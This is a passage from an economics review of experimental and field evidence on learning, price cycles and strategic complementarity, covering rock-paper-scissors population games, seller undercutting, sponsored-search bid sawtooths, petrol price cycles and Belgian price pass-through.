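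They conclude that a designer need not be firmly above the threshold because being close to it works just as well, but this may be too strong. At $\beta = 18$, player 2's best price is between 15.2 and 16.6 whatever player 1 announces, so he hardly has to predict player 1's price. At $\beta = 0$, it ranges from 4 to 24. The $\beta = 0$ game therefore differs from the others in both the slope's sign and the steepness of player 2's best response, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The two do not always go together. In the two-creator example under the proportional rule, creator 1's cross-partial at the equilibrium is close to zero, but her best response is very steep.

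The experiment provides better evidence against another rival explanation, that players simply learned to match prices because a larger $\beta$ penalizes mismatches more. Nearly half of all opening prices were 20, and fewer than a tenth were between 15 and 17, so 20 was the obvious choice for players who only wanted to match. They moved towards 16 instead. A model where player 2 best-responds to the price he expects also predicted his choices significantly better than one where he copies it. Random partners made collusion difficult, too. At $\beta = 0$, a pair who agreed on prices in advance would have chosen 24 and 12.

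In *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, Healy compared five mechanisms for funding public goods when people don't know each other's valuations. His subjects seemed to best-respond to what others had done recently. The efficient mechanisms that are globally stable under such behaviour achieved the highest efficiency. The Walker mechanism, which is unstable in theory, did not converge.

Complementarity seems to help less when there are several equilibria. Chen and Gazzale cite a 1998 experiment by James Cox and Mark Walker on Cournot duopolies, which become supermodular when the order of one firm's outputs is reversed. Subjects reached the equilibrium when it was unique and stable. In a second duopoly with three equilibria, an unstable one in the interior and two at the boundary, they did not play any of them.

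None of these games has a quality spillover, because no player's work improves a competitor's product. Player 1's output does harm player 2 directly, which is a spillover in Cooper and John's sense.

### Cycles and the speed of adjustment

Rock-paper-scissors is a natural game for studying cycles because its best responses run in a circle and its only equilibrium is mixed. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) gave subjects versions of the game with different payoffs but the same equilibrium. In that equilibrium, players choose rock and paper a quarter of the time each and scissors half the time, for an average payoff of 48.

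In the stable version a draw pays 36, a win 66 or 96, and a loss 24 or 30. Players who gradually move towards their best responses should spiral into the equilibrium. In the unstable version a draw pays 60, a win 66 or 72, and a loss 0 or 30. Here play should spiral outwards until it reaches a fixed loop.

Subjects played in groups of eight, and each earned the payoff of their choice against the group's average mixture. A coloured map on the screen showed what every possible mixture would currently earn. Cason and colleagues varied how subjects could adjust their choices. In two treatments, subjects could move at any time during a three-minute period. Moves were instant in one of these treatments and gradual in the other, where going from one pure action to another took ten seconds. In the remaining two treatments, everyone chose simultaneously every nine seconds. One allowed any mixture,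 while the other allowed only a single action.

The experimenters measured cycling by drawing a line outwards from the equilibrium and counting how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. The rotation index is the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum. It is 1 if every crossing is in the predicted direction and 0 if crossings are equally common in both directions.

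| Adjustment | Rotation index, stable | Rotation index, unstable | Squared distance from equilibrium, stable | Squared distance from equilibrium, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time, slow | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Any time, instant | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| Every 9 seconds, mixtures | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Every 9 seconds, single actions | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.093 | 0.129 |

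Play was further from equilibrium in the unstable game under every rule. Slow adjustment produced the smallest and most regular cycles. In a third game, where best responses cycled in the opposite direction, play also reversed direction, which drift or boredom would not easily explain.

Cycles in the stable game usually shrank from one period to the next, but they never died out, as theory had predicted they would. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjust in steps that are too large. In their analysis, cycles can persist in the stable game once steps exceed a critical size, much as the two creators converge when they take small steps but overshoot when they take large ones. The ordering of the distances roughly fits this explanation, since people can make the largest jumps when they choose simultaneously between single actions.

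Studies disagree about whether simultaneous play cycles in the stable game. The two low index values in the table are not significantly different from zero, but *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) reports two mathematical mistakes in the procedure for counting cycles. After correcting them and placing the line used for counting at positions throughout the strategy space, it finds significant cycles in these treatments too. The distances from equilibrium don't depend on where the line is placed.

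Despite cycling, subjects in the unstable games earned more than the equilibrium payoff, averaging between 48.8 and 50.7. In the two-creator example, by contrast, both creators earn less over the cycle than in equilibrium.

### Sellers who undercut each other

A later experiment, *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2021), is closer to a market. Six sellers offer the same product at prices up to 1.80, and simulated customers buy from the cheapest seller they happen to see. In the unstable version, two thirds of customers see one price and a third see two, so the most expensive seller sells 67 units and the cheapest sells 133.

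Suppose all six sellers charge about the same price. Each wants to undercut the others slightly. This stops being worthwhile at 0.90, where the cheapest seller earns 120, because a seller can also earn 120 by charging 1.80 and serving only customers who see no other price. Below 0.90, a seller would rather raise its price to 1.80, and once several have done so, undercutting becomes profitable again. In the symmetric equilibrium, sellers randomise between 0.90 and 1.80. In the stable version, where 80% of customers see one price, 10% see two and 10% see three, simple learning should lead to the equilibrium.

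The experiment covered 39 markets, nine of them with business professionals, many of whom had set prices in their jobs. When sellers could see their rivals' prices and their own potential profits, the median price in the stable version was between 1.47 and 1.50, compared with the predicted 1.48. In the unstable version, it was between 1.32 and 1.34, above the predicted 1.20.

Prices still kept moving in both versions. Sellers undercut each other until prices bunched together at a low level, a few jumped up, others followed, and the undercutting resumed. With instant price changes, the unstable version's cycles were about two thirds larger than the stable version's. When the software made prices move slowly, the unstable version's cycles were only 17% larger, and there were about half as many cycles per period. The cycles did not fade by the end of a period in either version. The pooled prices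 from the stable version were close to the equilibrium distribution, so an analyst who looked only at them could easily have missed the cycles.

Groups stayed together for the whole session, so prices above equilibrium in the unstable version might reflect tacit collusion as well as learning. However, median prices were higher in markets where sellers could not see what their rivals charged, which is some evidence against deliberate collusion. The professionals' cycles were less regular than the students' but not significantly smaller.

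As in rock-paper-scissors, there is no quality spillover. A seller's price affects rivals only by taking their customers.

### Bidding for attention

Outside the laboratory, software can keep a cycle going around the clock. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) studies Overture, which sold advertising positions next to search results. In 2002 and 2003, the highest bidder for a keyword got the top position, the next highest got the second, and each generally paid its own bid per click.

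Suppose a click is worth \$0.60 to one advertiser and \$0.80 to another, and the minimum bid is \$0.05. The two outbid each other by a cent at a time until the second bids \$0.61. The first then drops to \$0.05, since it will be in second place anyway. The second drops to \$0.06, and the climb starts again. Plotted over time, the bids form a sawtooth. In a year of bids on 1,000 popular markets, Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords and most of the time.

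Many advertisers left the bidding to a program that sought the highest position available below a stated maximum, which is not quite a best response. Edelman and Ostrovsky use an estimate that an advertisement in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one in first place. On that estimate, second place at \$0.05 per click is worth more to the first advertiser than first place at any price above about \$0.17. An advertiser maximising its profit from each move would therefore drop to second place at about \$0.17, not at \$0.60. Bids would still cycle, but they would rise much less before falling, so the height of the observed cycles may reflect the program more than the advertisers' incentives.

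The auction resembles the winner-takes-all game in which effort comes in discrete steps, where creators also outdo each other until one gives up. Advertisers divide a limited amount of attention, but one advertisement does not make another better.

Changing the payment rule can remove the incentive to cycle. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each advertiser pays the value of the clicks that others lose because of its presence, and its best bid is its true value, whatever the others do. Edelman and Ostrovsky used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value and estimated what Overture would have earned under VCG. Revenue would have been 7% higher on average for keywords with at least ten bidders, but across all keywords the average ratio of estimated VCG revenue to actual revenue was 0.66, a fall of about a third. They regard these estimates as lower bounds, because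 an advertiser's true value may exceed its highest bid. They consider the keywords with at least ten bidders more relevant because competition was growing.

By 2005, Google and Yahoo had moved to rules based on second-price auctions. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes for twelve days. On both sites, an advertiser kept the top position for a median of 14 minutes. The value of a click is unlikely to change that often, but Edelman and Ostrovsky had no bid data for this period, so they could not rule out a technical cause. For "car rent" on Yahoo, the same company stayed on top throughout.

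### Petrol prices

Retail petrol prices often follow the reverse pattern, falling slowly and then jumping. Edelman and Ostrovsky cite Michael Noel's work on Toronto stations as an example. Cason and colleagues cite Zhongmin Wang's 2009 study of an Australian rule that made stations set prices simultaneously. The rule significantly changed the stations' behaviour, which fits the laboratory evidence that timing matters.

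Pump prices can cycle for several reasons, which cannot be separated using prices alone. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that two forward-looking sellers who take turns setting prices can undercut each other and then return to a high price in equilibrium, even though neither is still learning. A station that raises its price and waits for others to follow could also be colluding, and wholesale costs change in the meantime. One advantage of Cason and colleagues' experiment over petrol data is that costs are fixed in the laboratory.

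### How strongly firms respond to rivals' prices

Researchers can also use price data to measure strategic complementarity in markets without visible cycles. This is difficult because competing firms influence each other's prices, and because they often face the same costs, which move their prices together even if neither responds to the other. Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2019), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices*, used detailed data on Belgian manufacturers and instrumental variables, which isolate changes in rivals' prices that do not come from the firm's own decisions. They found that a typical firm raises its price by 4% when its competitors raise theirs by 10%, and by 6% when its own costs rise by 10%.

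These responses are well short of one for one, which suggests convergence. If every firm's costs rise by 10% and every firm responds in the typical way, prices first go up by 6%. Each firm then reacts to the others' increases, which brings the total increase to 8.4%, then 9.4%, and eventually 10%. A firm whose costs alone rise by 10% raises its price by only about 6%, because competition from firms whose costs have not risen limits the increase.

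The average combines small and large firms, which respond very differently. An earlier version of the study, Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings, *International Shocks and Domestic Prices*, found that small firms pass on their own cost changes in full and do not respond to competitors. Large firms respond about equally to both, with elasticities of around 0.5. Logit demand, from the section on cross-partials, would produce a similar pattern. With no production costs, a firm's best price under logit demand is $1/(1 - s_i)$, where $s_i$ is its share of the customers. A firm with 1% of the market charges about 1.01, and its share is so small that rivals can't change this price by much. A firm with half the market charges 2, and its best price moves noticeably when rivals' prices change its share.

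The Belgian estimates concern prices, and a competitor's price does not improve a firm's product. The research budgets discussed earlier do involve quality spillovers, but those estimates show only the direction of the response, not whether the firms settle down. The laboratory games track whether play settles, but they have no quality spillovers. To test the two-creator cycle directly, an experiment would have to let one participant's effort improve another's product and compare a proportional rule with provisional allocation. It would also need generous payments, because under the proportional rule creator 1 gains only 0.009 of the audience's value by working when creator 2 is idle. Chen and Gazzale's subjects often missed the equilibrium price by a unit or more when a one-unit error cost them about a cent.
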